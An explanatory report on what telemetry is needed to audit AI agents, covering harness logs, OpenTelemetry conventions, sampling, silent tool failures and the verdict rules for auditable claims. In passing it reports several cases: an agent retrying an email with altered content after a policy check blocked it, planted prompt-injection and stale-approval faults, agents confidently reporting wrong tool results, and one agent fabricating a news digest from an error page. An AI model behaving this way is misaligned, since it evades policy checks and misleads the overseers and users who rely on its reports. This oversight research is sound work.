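# What telemetry is needed to show that AI agents and automated workflows behaved correctly

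## How AI agents act and what records they leave

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and uses tools to carry them out, such as reading files, querying a database, sending an email or paying an invoice. An automated workflow can do the same jobs by following steps that people fixed in advance, some of which may call a model. When an agent or workflow sends a document to the wrong person or pays a bill twice, someone has to establish afterwards what it did and whether it had permission. Often nobody was watching, so they have to rely on telemetry, the data that a running system emits about itself. How much telemetry can show depends on what it covers and which software wrote it.

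*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) audits a month of emails from an invented example, a document agent run by a firm. The agent may read one matter folder (the files belonging to a single case), summarize it, and email documents, including to people outside the firm. A separate program, the authorization server, issues each permission, or grant, as a signed token. Every email that leaves the firm has to pass through a mail gateway, which logs the delivery and computes a hash of each attachment, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. Zhao and colleagues constructed the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the example is useful for reasoning about evidence but can't be used to estimate how often real agents misbehave.

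### One turn of an agent

The model inside such an agent only produces text, so it can't open a folder or send an email itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, the model emits a structured request and other software runs the operation. That software is usually the harness, the program that calls the model, executes the tool calls and, in most cases, writes the log. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness and examines the source code of eleven harnesses for coding agents. The smallest has about 100 lines, while the largest have around a million and include permission rules, dozens of tools and sandboxes that isolate whatever the agent executes.

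Suppose someone at the firm asks the document agent to summarize the folder and send the summary to outside counsel. The turn then goes roughly like this:

1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive: standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the arguments it takes, and the user's request.
2. The harness sends the context to the model. The model returns a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with named arguments. Here the function reads files and the argument is the folder.
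3. The harness checks the call against its own rules, if it has any, runs the function and collects the output.
4. The harness adds the call and its output to the context and sends everything back to the model, which returns another call, this time to send an email with a given recipient and attachment.
5. The harness runs that call too and returns the result. The loop stops when the model answers in ordinary text, for instance that the summary is on its way.

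That closing message is model output like everything else the model produces. It is not a delivery receipt.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Before the user's message, the Codex harness inserts a description of the sandbox and its permissions, any instructions from the developer's configuration, further instructions from several places, and the current working directory. To read a file, the model returns the name of the shell tool, the command to run, and a call identifier. The harness attaches the same identifier to the output. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes an equivalent arrangement for Claude, in which each request has an identifier, a tool name, and an input. The identifier makes it easy to match requests with results within a run, but it isn't automatically passed on to outside systems such as a mail gateway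 or a bank.

Two features of the loop make the record harder to interpret later. First, the provider's server arranges part of the prompt and supplies the content of the system message, so the request that the harness sent does not exactly match the text that the model processed. Second, a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once. Past a threshold, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, also checks for overflow as a regular phase of its loop. A contract that the model read near the start of a run may therefore be missing, or present only in condensed form, by the time the model chooses a recipient.

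The harness normally runs the tools, but Anthropic offers versions of web search, page fetching and code execution that run on its own servers. Several searches can happen there before any response reaches the customer's application, which then receives an account of which tools ran and what they returned.

### Workflows, and the mixtures in between

The industry uses the word "agent" loosely. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows by what controls the next step. In a workflow, models and tools follow code paths that a programmer wrote in advance, while in an agent, the model directs its own process and tool use.

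Whether a task is built as a workflow or an agent affects which records are needed to show what it did. Suppose the firm builds its task as a workflow. Every evening, a script lists the new documents in the folder, calls a model to summarize them, and emails the summary to an address in a configuration file. Anyone who has the version that ran can see where the email was supposed to go. If the firm builds the same task as an agent, the model chooses the recipient and the attachment, and decides whether to send anything at all. Values like these, which determine what an action does, are its effect-setting arguments. In the agent, they may not exist until the run produces them, and if no component records them then, they can't be recovered later from a configuration file. The workflow still needs run records, because the script shows only what should have happened.

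Most deployed systems seem to fall between the two. In one common design, a model sorts incoming messages and fixed code handles each category, so the model makes only one decision in an otherwise predictable path. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) reports that 16 of the 20 deployments whose teams were interviewed used structured workflows. One of these, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approvals, always runs coverage lookup, medical necessity review and risk identification in that order, but an agent chooses how to complete each subtask. An investigator could check the order of the stages against the code, but would need records of the run to see what the agent did within a stage.

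In the accompanying survey, 68% of deployed systems ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks. Newer deployments may well run more steps unattended.

### Which components can write a record

One email from the document agent passes through several pieces of software, and each can keep its own account of it.

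The harness can log the context, arguments and output of every tool call it executes, along with any confirmation the user clicked. Zhao and colleagues' "agent log" is a record of this kind. It is often the only record available. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none in which anything other than the harness wrote records, so a reader has no second account to compare.

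The model provider receives each request and returns each tool call, so it can store both. In one set of runs, Dai and colleagues found that the provider's stored copy matched their own external log byte for byte. Such a copy shows what the model requested, but not whether the requested action, such as sending an email, took place. There may also be no copy if the customer has chosen what Bolin describes as zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not keep the customer's data.

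The authorization server can record who approved which permission, for what, and when. In the example, the firm's identity team exports this log, and the people who run the agent play no part in writing it. The grant log shows that a permission existed, but other records are needed to show whether the agent used it.

Tools can keep logs, and so can a gateway placed in front of them. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes a gateway between agents and tools that records at least the time, the tool's address, the operation and the outcome, without reading prompts or message contents. That record would show that the agent sent an email at 9:14, but not what the email said. The mail gateway in Zhao and colleagues' example also records details such as the recipient and the attachment's hash. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) instead puts the recorder in a component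 that signs every call for which the agent needs a credential. Because those calls cannot proceed without a signature, the component can write one record per action. Editing a local file requires no credential, however, so such edits appear only in the reports of the agent's own runtime.

The action finally reaches the target system, where it takes effect. This could be a database that changes a row, a bank that books a payment, or the mail server at outside counsel's office. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that services record each request as it arrived at their boundary rather than as the agent reports it. The paper is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and is not itself a standard. Under the proposal, users' systems, agents and services would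 each write their own records and link them through a correlation identifier, a shared value that travels with the request and lets an investigator match entries across logs. Without one, investigators have to compare times and contents, which gets difficult when an agent sends forty similar emails in an hour. A target system often belongs to another organization, which may have no reason to hand over its logs.

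### Logs, metrics, spans and traces

Telemetry comes in a few standard forms, whichever component emits it. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, from an open-source project for collecting such data, defines a log as a timestamped message from a service or other component. For the document agent, one log entry might read:

`2026-03-02T09:14:07Z doc-agent send_email to=counsel@example.org file=summary.pdf corr=tx-08 result=accepted`

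A metric is numeric data aggregated over a period, such as an error rate or a count of requests. The email above survives in it only as part of a total:

`2026-03-02 09:00-10:00 doc-agent emails_sent=41 errors=0`

A span represents a single unit of work. It has a name, timing data and whatever further details the programmer chose to attach:

`trace=7f span=b4 parent=a1 name=send_email start=09:14:06.180 duration=820ms corr=tx-08`

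A trace links the spans of one request, or of one agent run, beneath a root span that covers the whole:

`trace=7f: a1 run [b1 model call, b2 read_folder, b3 model call, b4 send_email, b5 model call]`

Researchers who study agents tend to use "trace" more broadly. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include instructions, retrieved documents, tool outputs, memory operations and messages between agents. The two usages are compatible, because a span can record the full text of an email or only the time it took to send. Two firms can therefore both truthfully say that they trace their agents, even if only one could reconstruct what an email contained.

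### What an investigator asks

The document agent example is based on a scenario in *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). An agent looks up customer records, calls an outside service, and then writes and sends an email for a human operator. A day later, the recipient complains that the email disclosed confidential information. The investigator has three questions.

An account of what happened when an agent sent an email has to cover which records the agent read, what the email contained and where it went, and probably also whether an earlier attempt failed. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which a policy check blocked an agent's first email, and the agent then retried with altered content and got a person's approval. If the log held only the final send, that would look like an ordinary email.

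To determine whether the action was allowed, an investigator needs the policy that applied at the time and a record of any required permission, neither of which is in a delivery log.

The email may have involved a user who made the request, an agent that interpreted it, a skill (a packaged capability that the agent invoked), a tool, an outside service, and perhaps a person who approved a step. The log entry closest to the harm may contain only the name of the account that sent the email, which isn't enough to determine who was responsible.

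## How auditing behaviour differs from monitoring uptime and performance

A firm that runs an agent usually has some telemetry already, because its engineers need it to keep services running. An investigator will naturally look there first. If an agent sent a questionable email, this telemetry can generally show whether the email tool was working at the time and how fast it was, but not whether the agent should have sent the email.

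Conventional monitoring tracks availability (the share of time in which a service responds), latency (how long a response takes), error rate (the share of requests that fail) and load (the number of requests coming in). For language models, engineers also count tokens, the fragments of text by which providers charge. According to *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026), established products such as Datadog and Prometheus measure processor use, memory, network latency and the success rate of calls to other programs.

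Suppose the document agent sends its summary to opposing counsel instead of the firm's outside counsel. The mail gateway accepts the message within two seconds and returns a success code, and the run uses a normal number of tokens. Every figure on the dashboard is normal and accurate, but the firm has disclosed a client's file. None of these measures depends on the recipient, so no alarm threshold on them could have caught the mistake.

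Cloud systems treat a service as healthy if it returns HTTP 200, the web's standard signal that a request succeeded, but *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that this is not evidence of correctness. It adds that agents can fail long after the cause, as when an outdated memory entry read at step 3 does no visible harm until step 18.

### The two practices side by side

| | Monitoring | Auditing |
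|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the service up, fast and affordable? | Did this action match what the agent was allowed and asked to do? |
| Unit of record | A request, or a total over a minute or an hour | One action, with the permission and any approval behind it |
| Sampling | Common, since a fraction is enough to show trends | None, if the claim covers every action |
| Content | Mostly names, timings and counts | Effect-setting arguments, plus any input the policy refers to |
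| Retention | Often days or weeks | As long as someone may dispute the action |
| Editing | Operators filter, redact and delete as they need | Nobody can change an entry unnoticed |
| Readers | Engineers who run the system | Auditors, regulators, courts, people the action affected |

Most of these differences follow from who reads the data. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, finds that research on observing agents has mainly served the engineers who operate them. When a trade goes wrong, a firm's risk, compliance and audit staff have to reconstruct what information the agent had, why it traded and whether it was authorized. They have to do this independently of the engineers, who can fill gaps in a log from memory or by asking a colleague.

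Logs kept long enough for debugging may not be kept long enough for an audit. On Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents, developers read logs through a rolling window of recent entries, and *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) found no archive behind it. The window may be enough to fix a bug the same afternoon, but if a complaint arrives three months later, the entries are gone, even if the law requires them to be kept that long.

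Auditors do not necessarily need more data of every kind. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that users may not understand an exhaustive trace, outsiders harmed by the agent may be unable to access it, and it may contain more data about workers and customers than the dispute requires. The paper distinguishes a trace, which only records an event, from accountability evidence, which also links the event to the authority behind it, the policy, the resulting change and the responsible actor, and supports a procedure through which someone can challenge the action and alter its consequences.

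### What a sample of runs can support

Storing every trace is expensive, so monitoring pipelines often keep a fraction of them. A random tenth of the requests gives nearly the same average latency as all of them, but it is likely to miss a rare violation.

Take a document agent that completes 10,000 runs in a month, three of which send a file to the wrong person. The pipeline keeps one run in ten at random. Each violating run has a 0.9 chance of being among the discarded ones, and the chance that the pipeline discards all three is:

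`0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729`

About 73% of the time, then, the investigator has no trace of any of the three. To have a 95% chance of keeping at least one, the firm would have to store roughly 63% of its runs. Even that wouldn't guarantee a trace of the particular email someone complains about.

Now suppose reviewers examine all 1,000 of the stored runs and find nothing wrong. If the true violation rate is *r*, the probability of such a clean sample is (1 − *r*)^1000. The largest rate that would still produce one at least 5% of the time comes from setting this to 0.05:

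`r = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003`

The reviewers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows about 30 misdirected emails in 10,000 runs. Three thousand clean runs would lower the bound to about 0.1%. A sample can show that violations are rare, but showing that every email went to a permitted recipient requires a record of every email. The bound also holds only if the pipeline chose the runs at random and reviewers could recognize a violation from what it stored, which must include the recipient.

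Some pipelines wait until runs have finished and then keep the records of all slow or failed ones. This helps engineers a lot, but it doesn't ensure that the record of the email to opposing counsel is kept, because that run was neither slow nor failed.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI

The contents of a span depend heavily on defaults, and the most widely shared defaults for agents come from OpenTelemetry. Its semantic conventions are agreed field names that let products from different vendors interpret the same data. According to the database vendor Greptime (2026), OpenTelemetry set up a generative AI group in April 2024 to cover model calls, and later extended the work to agents, tool calls, message content and evaluation.

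In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* still had "Development" status. It required the name of the operation and, for model calls, the provider, and recommended token counts among other fields. Prompts, outputs, system instructions and tool definitions were all opt-in, as were tool arguments, tool results and the list of retrieved documents. With only the default fields, the span for an email might contain:

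`gen_ai.operation.name=execute_tool gen_ai.tool.name=send_email gen_ai.tool.call.id=call_52 duration=820ms`

The default span shows that the agent called the email tool. The recipient and attachment belong in the arguments field, which is recorded only if someone turned it on beforehand. For this reason, Nian and colleagues measure whether an action appears in the record separately from whether enough of its fields survive to reconstruct it. The default span would do well on the first measure but badly on the second.

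OpenTelemetry has sensible reasons for leaving content out. Messages are often large and sensitive, storage costs money, regulations may apply, and a firm may want to give fewer people access to user data than to operational data. Developers who do want content can put it on the spans themselves, which the conventions consider suitable for settings such as pre-production testing. For production systems with high volume or sensitive data, the recommended pattern is to store the content elsewhere and put a reference on the span. (What a stored prompt would have to include is a question of its own.)

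Sampling has the same limitation. A sampler may decide whether to keep a span when the span begins, so the conventions list the attributes that a program should supply at that point. For a tool call, the only attribute listed is the operation name. A sampler that relied on this list could tell that a span was a tool call, but not that the call had a suspicious recipient.

Even with every optional field turned on, the telemetry would not record whether an action was permitted. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's identifier, name and version. The company TinyFish argues in a commentary that these fields identify the software that ran but not who authorized it. TinyFish found no attribute that records whether a policy permitted a tool call or a person approved it, and none that links an approval to a specific action. A firm can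 add its own attributes, but other vendors' products won't be able to interpret them.

The conventions have since moved to a separate repository that OpenTelemetry (2026) created in May, and *Moved*, a notice on the old page, directs readers there. The most recent detailed account is *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post by Wang (2026) for the vendor TrueFoundry. On 21 August 2026 the new repository still had Development status and no official release. Its text covers planning steps, workflows and memory operations, and defines a standard event for evaluation results, though a separate program has to do the evaluating. The event that carries prompts and outputs remains opt-in, and not every programming language supports it.

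An unfinished standard causes more trouble for auditors than for engineers. Under the April text, software that emitted version 1.36.0 or earlier should keep doing so until someone opts in to the newer format. Two services at the same firm may therefore use different names for the same thing, and anyone searching a year of spans has to know which version each service used.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tested how well OpenTelemetry-style spans reveal faults in agent runs. They generated 240 multi-step runs and planted a fault in half of them. The faults included instructions hidden in content the agent read, user constraints that disappeared when the harness condensed the context, and old approvals the agent reused after a rollback. Checks based on the spans caught 23.3% of the faulty runs and wrongly flagged 35% of the normal ones. Checks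 based only on a log of tool calls caught 16.7%, with no false alarms. Checks based on fuller records, which also covered approvals and what the harness moved into and out of context and memory, caught 98.3%, again with no false alarms.

The last figure is probably close to a best case, since Shah and Kathrotia designed the records and also chose the faults. The false alarms are more informative. The checks flagged privileged actions that someone had approved, because the spans held no lasting record of approvals.

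### Tool failures that raise no error

In the email example, the tool did what the agent requested. Tools can also fail while returning a success code, in which case the error rate stays flat and the agent carries on with a false result. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research APIs, the interfaces through which programs query scientific databases, with plausible mistakes such as writing `organism=human` where the database expects `human[orgn]`. Ten of the APIs ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count with a success code (status 200), and the worst count was 691 times too large. Eleven of the 15 failed silently when other faults were included, such as dropping a filter whose value had a typo. The mistakes were deliberate, so these numbers don't measure how often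 agents make them in ordinary work.

Agents are bad at noticing tool faults. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built ToolMaze, a benchmark of 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks. They ran each task without faults and then with four kinds of fault. Each fault was either explicit, such as a "404 not found" error, or implicit, such as a well-formed but wrong result like a negative stock count. It also either went away after the first call or persisted.

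Even when the prompt warned that tools might fail, agents recovered from implicit faults, which come without an error message, about 37 percentage points less often than from explicit ones. The gap was widest for temporary faults, which a retry would have fixed. Agents recovered from 81% of those that came with an error message and about 28% of those that didn't. Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks without faults but only about 6% of those with an implicit fault. A trace of such a run would show successful tool calls followed by a confident answer.

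Newer models still have this problem. Dip and colleagues gave three GPT-5.6 models counting tasks in which the server silently miscounted, and 70.2% of the answers were wrong. With seven open-weight models, the figure was 74.0%. Attaching a warning to the suspect result lowered this only to 70.1%. When the harness withheld the value instead, the error rate fell to 1.7%, mostly because the agents then reported that they couldn't determine the count.

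Dip and colleagues' harness had to send extra queries to detect the faults. Each wrong response was well formed and consistent with itself, so even a complete copy of it would not have revealed the fault. If a catalogue holds 120 human samples, for example, the counts of liver and non-liver human samples must add up to 120. An API that ignores the liver filter returns 120 for both queries, and the sum of 240 exposes the fault. A misnamed filter can be detected more easily by comparing the logged request with the API's published list of parameters, but only if the log includes the arguments.

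Checks on the response alone catch cruder errors. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) learned rules from normal runs, such as that a price is always positive. When a result broke a rule, they attached a notice and a list of alternative tools to it. On difficult ToolMaze tasks with implicit faults, completion rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. Their detector flagged 79.6% of such faults in an audit, but only 46% of a set drawn from real incidents and outside the learned rules. In Dip and colleagues' counting tasks, where the wrong number looked reasonable, rules of this type fired in only 3.5% of the faulty runs.

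*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 real failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent that Wu operates. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated governance checks, but all the automated indicators stayed green during every failure. The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. In one incident, a logging bug saved an error page where the agent expected news. The model turned the page into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent out as a routine digest. A monitor would have recorded a completed job and a delivered message.

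People found about 70% of these silent failures by reading the output. Wu included only incidents with a silent phase, all from one system, so the study can't show what share of agent failures are silent. It does suggest that adding more health checks of the same type won't reveal silent failures.

### Whether one pipeline can do both jobs

Many engineers would rather not build a second system for auditing, and their case is reasonable. Groves (2026), an engineer at Datadog, notes in the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* that spans that follow the conventions automatically pass through a firm's existing collection, sampling and redaction rules. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes using structured logs of model calls, tool calls and memory operations for debugging, compliance auditing and incident analysis. Auditing and monitoring also need the same timestamps and identifiers.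 Shah and Kathrotia say that their fuller records can travel as spans through existing tracing systems, and the records are small, averaging 524 bytes.

The automatic sampling and redaction that Groves counts as benefits can remove evidence an auditor needs. Sampling may discard the run in dispute, and a redaction rule may strip out the recipient's address. A shared pipeline would have to split before either step, sending sampled and redacted traces to the engineers' dashboard and a record of every consequential action to a separate store. That store would need longer retention and tighter access, and the engineers who run the agent shouldn't be able to edit it.

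OpenTelemetry's conventions already allow for part of this through an optional hook. The hook is the firm's own code, and it receives the full instructions, inputs and outputs of a model call, whether or not the sampler keeps the span. Since the model's output includes the tool call, the hook could save the requested recipient for every email. But the hook may also modify what it receives, so an auditor would want to know which version of its code was running. The April text also lists defining a common way to record references to the stored content as unfinished work.

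The firm would have to add its own fields for grants, policy decisions and approvals, and emit records from every place where the agent acts. As Wang notes, a gateway can't observe planning, local tools or calls that bypass it. Because the harness produces its own spans, the firm would still need an independent record of the email from the mail gateway or the recipient's server, linked to the spans by a shared correlation identifier.

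## What it takes to check a claim that an agent behaved correctly

People have to decide what the records should show before they can collect the right ones. "The agent behaved correctly" can mean different things, any of which can be true while another is false: the result was right, the agent kept the rules, someone had authorized the action, or the agent followed the required procedure.

### Four meanings of "correct"

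Suppose the firm bans passport numbers from email and requires a conflict-of-interest check before any document goes out. The document agent could then fail on one count and pass on the other three:

| What happened | Right result | Rules kept | Authorized | Procedure followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A partner approved the email and the agent took every required step, but the summary gave the wrong filing deadline | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
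| A partner approved an accurate summary without noticing that it contained a client's passport number | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside counsel received the right summary, but an hour after the grant had expired | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent skipped the conflict check, which would have found nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The categories overlap if a policy requires an approval or a set order of steps, since an unapproved email then also breaks a rule. But they require different evidence. A reviewer has to compare the summary with the folder to judge the result, and read the attachment to find the passport number. Checking authorization requires a record of the grant, and checking procedure requires the order of events, which agent logs often lack. Shah and Kathrotia describe an earlier experiment in which researchers replayed existing agent logs through a program that checks rules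 about sequence and time. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the program could do little more than flag risky types of action.

A correct result is weak evidence for the other three. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested agents on τ-bench, a benchmark where agents handle requests from simulated airline and shop customers. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task and had GPT-5 search the transcripts for violations. Depending on the model and the setting, 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained at least one violation. When only runs without violations counted as successes, GPT-5's success rate on the shop tasks fell from 79% to 58%. Mistral-Large-3's fell from 68% to 16%, which placed it below Kimi-K2-Thinking, though it had ranked above that model on the original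 score.

These figures include more than unauthorized actions, since misquoting a price to a customer disqualified a run just as a forbidden change to a booking did. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, but this check can't reveal violations that GPT-5 missed. They also found a few accidental successes, in which the simulated customer ended the conversation while confirming an action, so the agent never carried it out. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

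### Fixing the claim before reading the records

The firm in the email example states that "a person approves every external email". That sounds easy to check, but it leaves open which months it covers, what counts as approval, and where an auditor should look. Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an agent auditable only if four things are fixed before anyone reaches a verdict. For the firm, they fill them in like this:

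| Element | The firm's claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3. Each email with an attachment to an outside address must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. |
| Actions and period | All such emails that the agent sent from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and their writers | The agent's own log, the authorization server's grant log, and the mail gateway's delivery log, all of which the auditor can obtain |
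| Decision rule | The conditions under which these logs support or contradict the claim |

The new claim is weaker than the old one. It does not cover emails without attachments, and it allows one grant to list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve a batch at once. A client who read the original statement may have expected someone to look at each email.

Other claims need other decision rules. An auditor checking that "the deployed agent is the one we documented" would compare the identifiers in the run records with the documented versions of the model, the tool definitions and controls such as the approval step. No amount of logging can settle the claim that "our agent is safe", because it comes with no policy to check the logs against.

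The definition adapts a practice from accountancy. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets rules for professionals who check other people's statements, except those about past financial accounts. Before accepting a job, the professional must determine whether the criteria are suitable, including whether they are relevant, complete and neutral, and whether the necessary evidence is likely to be available. If either condition isn't met and nobody can fix the problem, the professional must normally decline.

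The standard also restricts changes to the terms partway through. The practitioner may agree to them only for a good reason, and may not disregard evidence gathered under the old terms. Without these restrictions, a firm that found an awkward email could redefine "external" to exclude it.

### The three verdicts

For a claim that every action met a policy, Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts:

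- **Contradicted:** the records establish that an action covered by the claim violated the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the period.
- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every covered action, and each of those actions complied.
- **Undecidable:** neither of these conditions holds. The auditor then names the missing record.

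Auditors needed a third verdict, "unknown", well before AI agents. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) gives an algorithm that checks logs against American health privacy rules and treats each fact as true, false or unknown. One example policy lets a hospital send a patient's health information only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has already consented.

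Suppose the records show that the recipient was the patient's doctor and that the patient had never consented. The algorithm resolves both points and returns what is left to check, which Garg and colleagues call the residual policy. Here, a person still has to determine whether the message was for treatment.

Garg and colleagues estimated that software could settle every condition in 17 of the 84 clauses about sending health information, and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. Some of the remaining conditions depend on beliefs or judgements, such as whether a hospital found a death suspicious. A log entry alone can't settle those, so auditors can't resolve every undecidable verdict by asking for better logging.

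### Why some records can't settle a claim

Zhao and colleagues prove that "undecidable" is sometimes the only defensible verdict. They assume that the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its own log but never invents any. They also assume there are independent writers, such as the mail gateway, that accurately record whatever passes through them in records the audited party can't alter. A decision rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

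Now compare two possible histories of the same month, in which emails a and b have valid grants and email c has none:

```
            Emails sent    Agent log    Claim
History 1   a, b           a, b         true
History 2   a, b, c        a, b         false
```

A rule that reads only the agent log gets the same input in both histories, so it has to return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in history 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in history 1, so the verdict must be "undecidable". Lemma 1 in the paper states that, for records of any kind, a sound rule must return "undecidable" if the same records fit both a history in which the claim holds and one in which it fails. A gateway log could separate these two histories, because email c would appear in it.

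The lemma concerns what is possible, so it holds even if History 2 is very improbable. History 2 might be improbable because, for example, the harness has logged thousands of earlier emails without a gap. A firm may reasonably act on that, but it would then be relying on the harness's track record rather than the March records. Soundness alone also doesn't make a rule useful, since a rule that always returned "undecidable" would be sound.

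A violation can be easier to establish. Suppose the records show that the agent sent an email, and a complete grant log contains no grant that covers it. Under the assumptions, the email record is not fabricated, so the agent sent the email in every history that fits the records. Because the grant log is complete, no covering grant existed in any of those histories. The claim is therefore false in all of them, whatever other records are missing (Proposition 1).

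Contradicting the claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. If the agent sent 400 emails in March, a single proven violation contradicts the claim, even if the delivery records of the other 399 are gone. To support the claim, the auditor has to match all 400 to grants and rule out a 401st. Zhao and colleagues also prove that the claim can't be supported if only the audited party recorded the actions or the approvals.

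Within the model, more evidence can change a verdict only if that verdict is "undecidable", because a new record can rule out more of the possible histories but can't restore one that earlier records excluded.

### The March emails in five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues apply the rule to the March claim in five situations, labelled A to E. All the records are constructed.

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step but lets the agent email any domain, although the task involves a single outside counsel. That broad permission is a fault worth reporting. But the configuration contains no record of any email, so the auditor cannot determine whether the March claim is true.

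In state B, the auditor has all three logs for an email called tx-19, sent on 4 March:

```
10:02:11  grant log    user:alvarez approves grant g-5531
10:02:14  agent log    agent sends tx-19 and names g-5531
10:02:15  gateway log  gateway delivers the email
```

The recipient and the attachment's hash match in all three, and the grant was valid when the agent sent the email. Email tx-19 met P-7, and the finding draws on records from three separate writers. The claim about the whole month lacks support until the auditor has matched every other delivery.

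State C concerns tx-23, an email with an attachment sent to `press@example.net` on 6 March. The agent log contains a confirmation from the agent's own chat interface under Alvarez's account, but no reference to a grant. Gateway records show that the email was delivered, and the complete grant log contains no grant that covers it. P-7 requires a grant from the authorization server, so the email violated the policy, which contradicts the March claim.

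The records can't show whether Alvarez wanted to stop the email, what Alvarez understood, or who is legally responsible. The finding that the agent sent tx-23, and not a person using the same account, depends on the agent's own log, and so on the assumption that the audited party never invents actions. That assumption seems reasonable here because a firm has little to gain from fabricating evidence of its own violation.

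In state D, the agent log for email tx-31 again lists no grant, and it also lacks a correlation identifier. A storage migration destroyed the authorization server's log for that hour, so a grant may have existed. The auditor marks the email undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

This rule gives firms an incentive to lose logs, because a firm that loses the log of an hour when violations occurred escapes a finding of violation. Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty when records are missing. A buyer could settle this by contract, for instance by treating every undecidable email as a breach of the duty to keep records.

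In state E, the agent log is signed and hash-chained (each entry contains a hash of the one before it), and it passes verification. It lists three external emails with attachments, while the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. The grant log has no matching entry, but the auditor can't say that the agent broke P-7 without knowing who sent the email. The auditor might be able to tell if the gateway had recorded which program connected to it.

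Matching every March email to a grant would have shown the auditor only that the emails were authorized. A summary sent to outside counsel could still have contained the wrong filing deadline.

### How accountants would handle the same emails

The extra email in state E is a familiar problem in financial auditing. ISA 315, an international auditing standard, distinguishes *occurrence* (the recorded events really happened) from *completeness* (every event that should have been recorded was recorded). According to guidance for exam candidates from the accountancy body ACCA, an auditor tests occurrence by picking sales from the ledger and looking for the invoices, dispatch notes and orders behind them. The test for completeness runs in the opposite direction, with the auditor starting from the orders and checking that each one reached the ledger.

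To check the document agent's emails, an auditor tests occurrence by tracing entries from the agent log to the gateway, and completeness by tracing deliveries from the gateway back to the agent log. An auditor who tested only occurrence in state E would have found nothing wrong, because the gateway has a delivery for each of the three logged emails.

The three verdicts also have rough counterparts in the IAASB's standard. A practitioner gives an unmodified conclusion if the evidence supports the statement, an adverse one if the statement is badly wrong, and no conclusion if too much evidence is missing. But the practitioner judges only whether the statement is right "in all material respects", so one unapproved email in 10,000 might not change the conclusion, even though it contradicts the March claim.

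Accountants can also issue a qualified conclusion, which accepts the statement "except for" a particular matter. In a limited assurance engagement, they do less work and report only whether they noticed anything to suggest that the statement is materially wrong. Zhao and colleagues set aside materiality, sampling and the auditor's independence, and they don't present their verdicts as assurance opinions.

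The strict rule makes sense for a claim about "every" email. A firm willing to tolerate rare exceptions could instead claim that 99.9% of its emails met P-7, but it would need a different decision rule and would have to say so before the audit.

### The five dimensions of an auditable agent

The March claim could be checked at all only because the right records existed. Nian and colleagues set out what an agent system has to record in general. They hold that a defensible verdict has five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and what protects the record from tampering. Each part corresponds to a dimension with two metrics:

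| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | *Action coverage rate:* share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record. *Record fidelity:* average share of the fields needed to reconstruct an action that survive, among actions in the record. |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | *Lifecycle phase coverage:* share of phases, such as retries and approvals, that the record shows. *Gap burden:* total length of the missing phases, in steps or time. |
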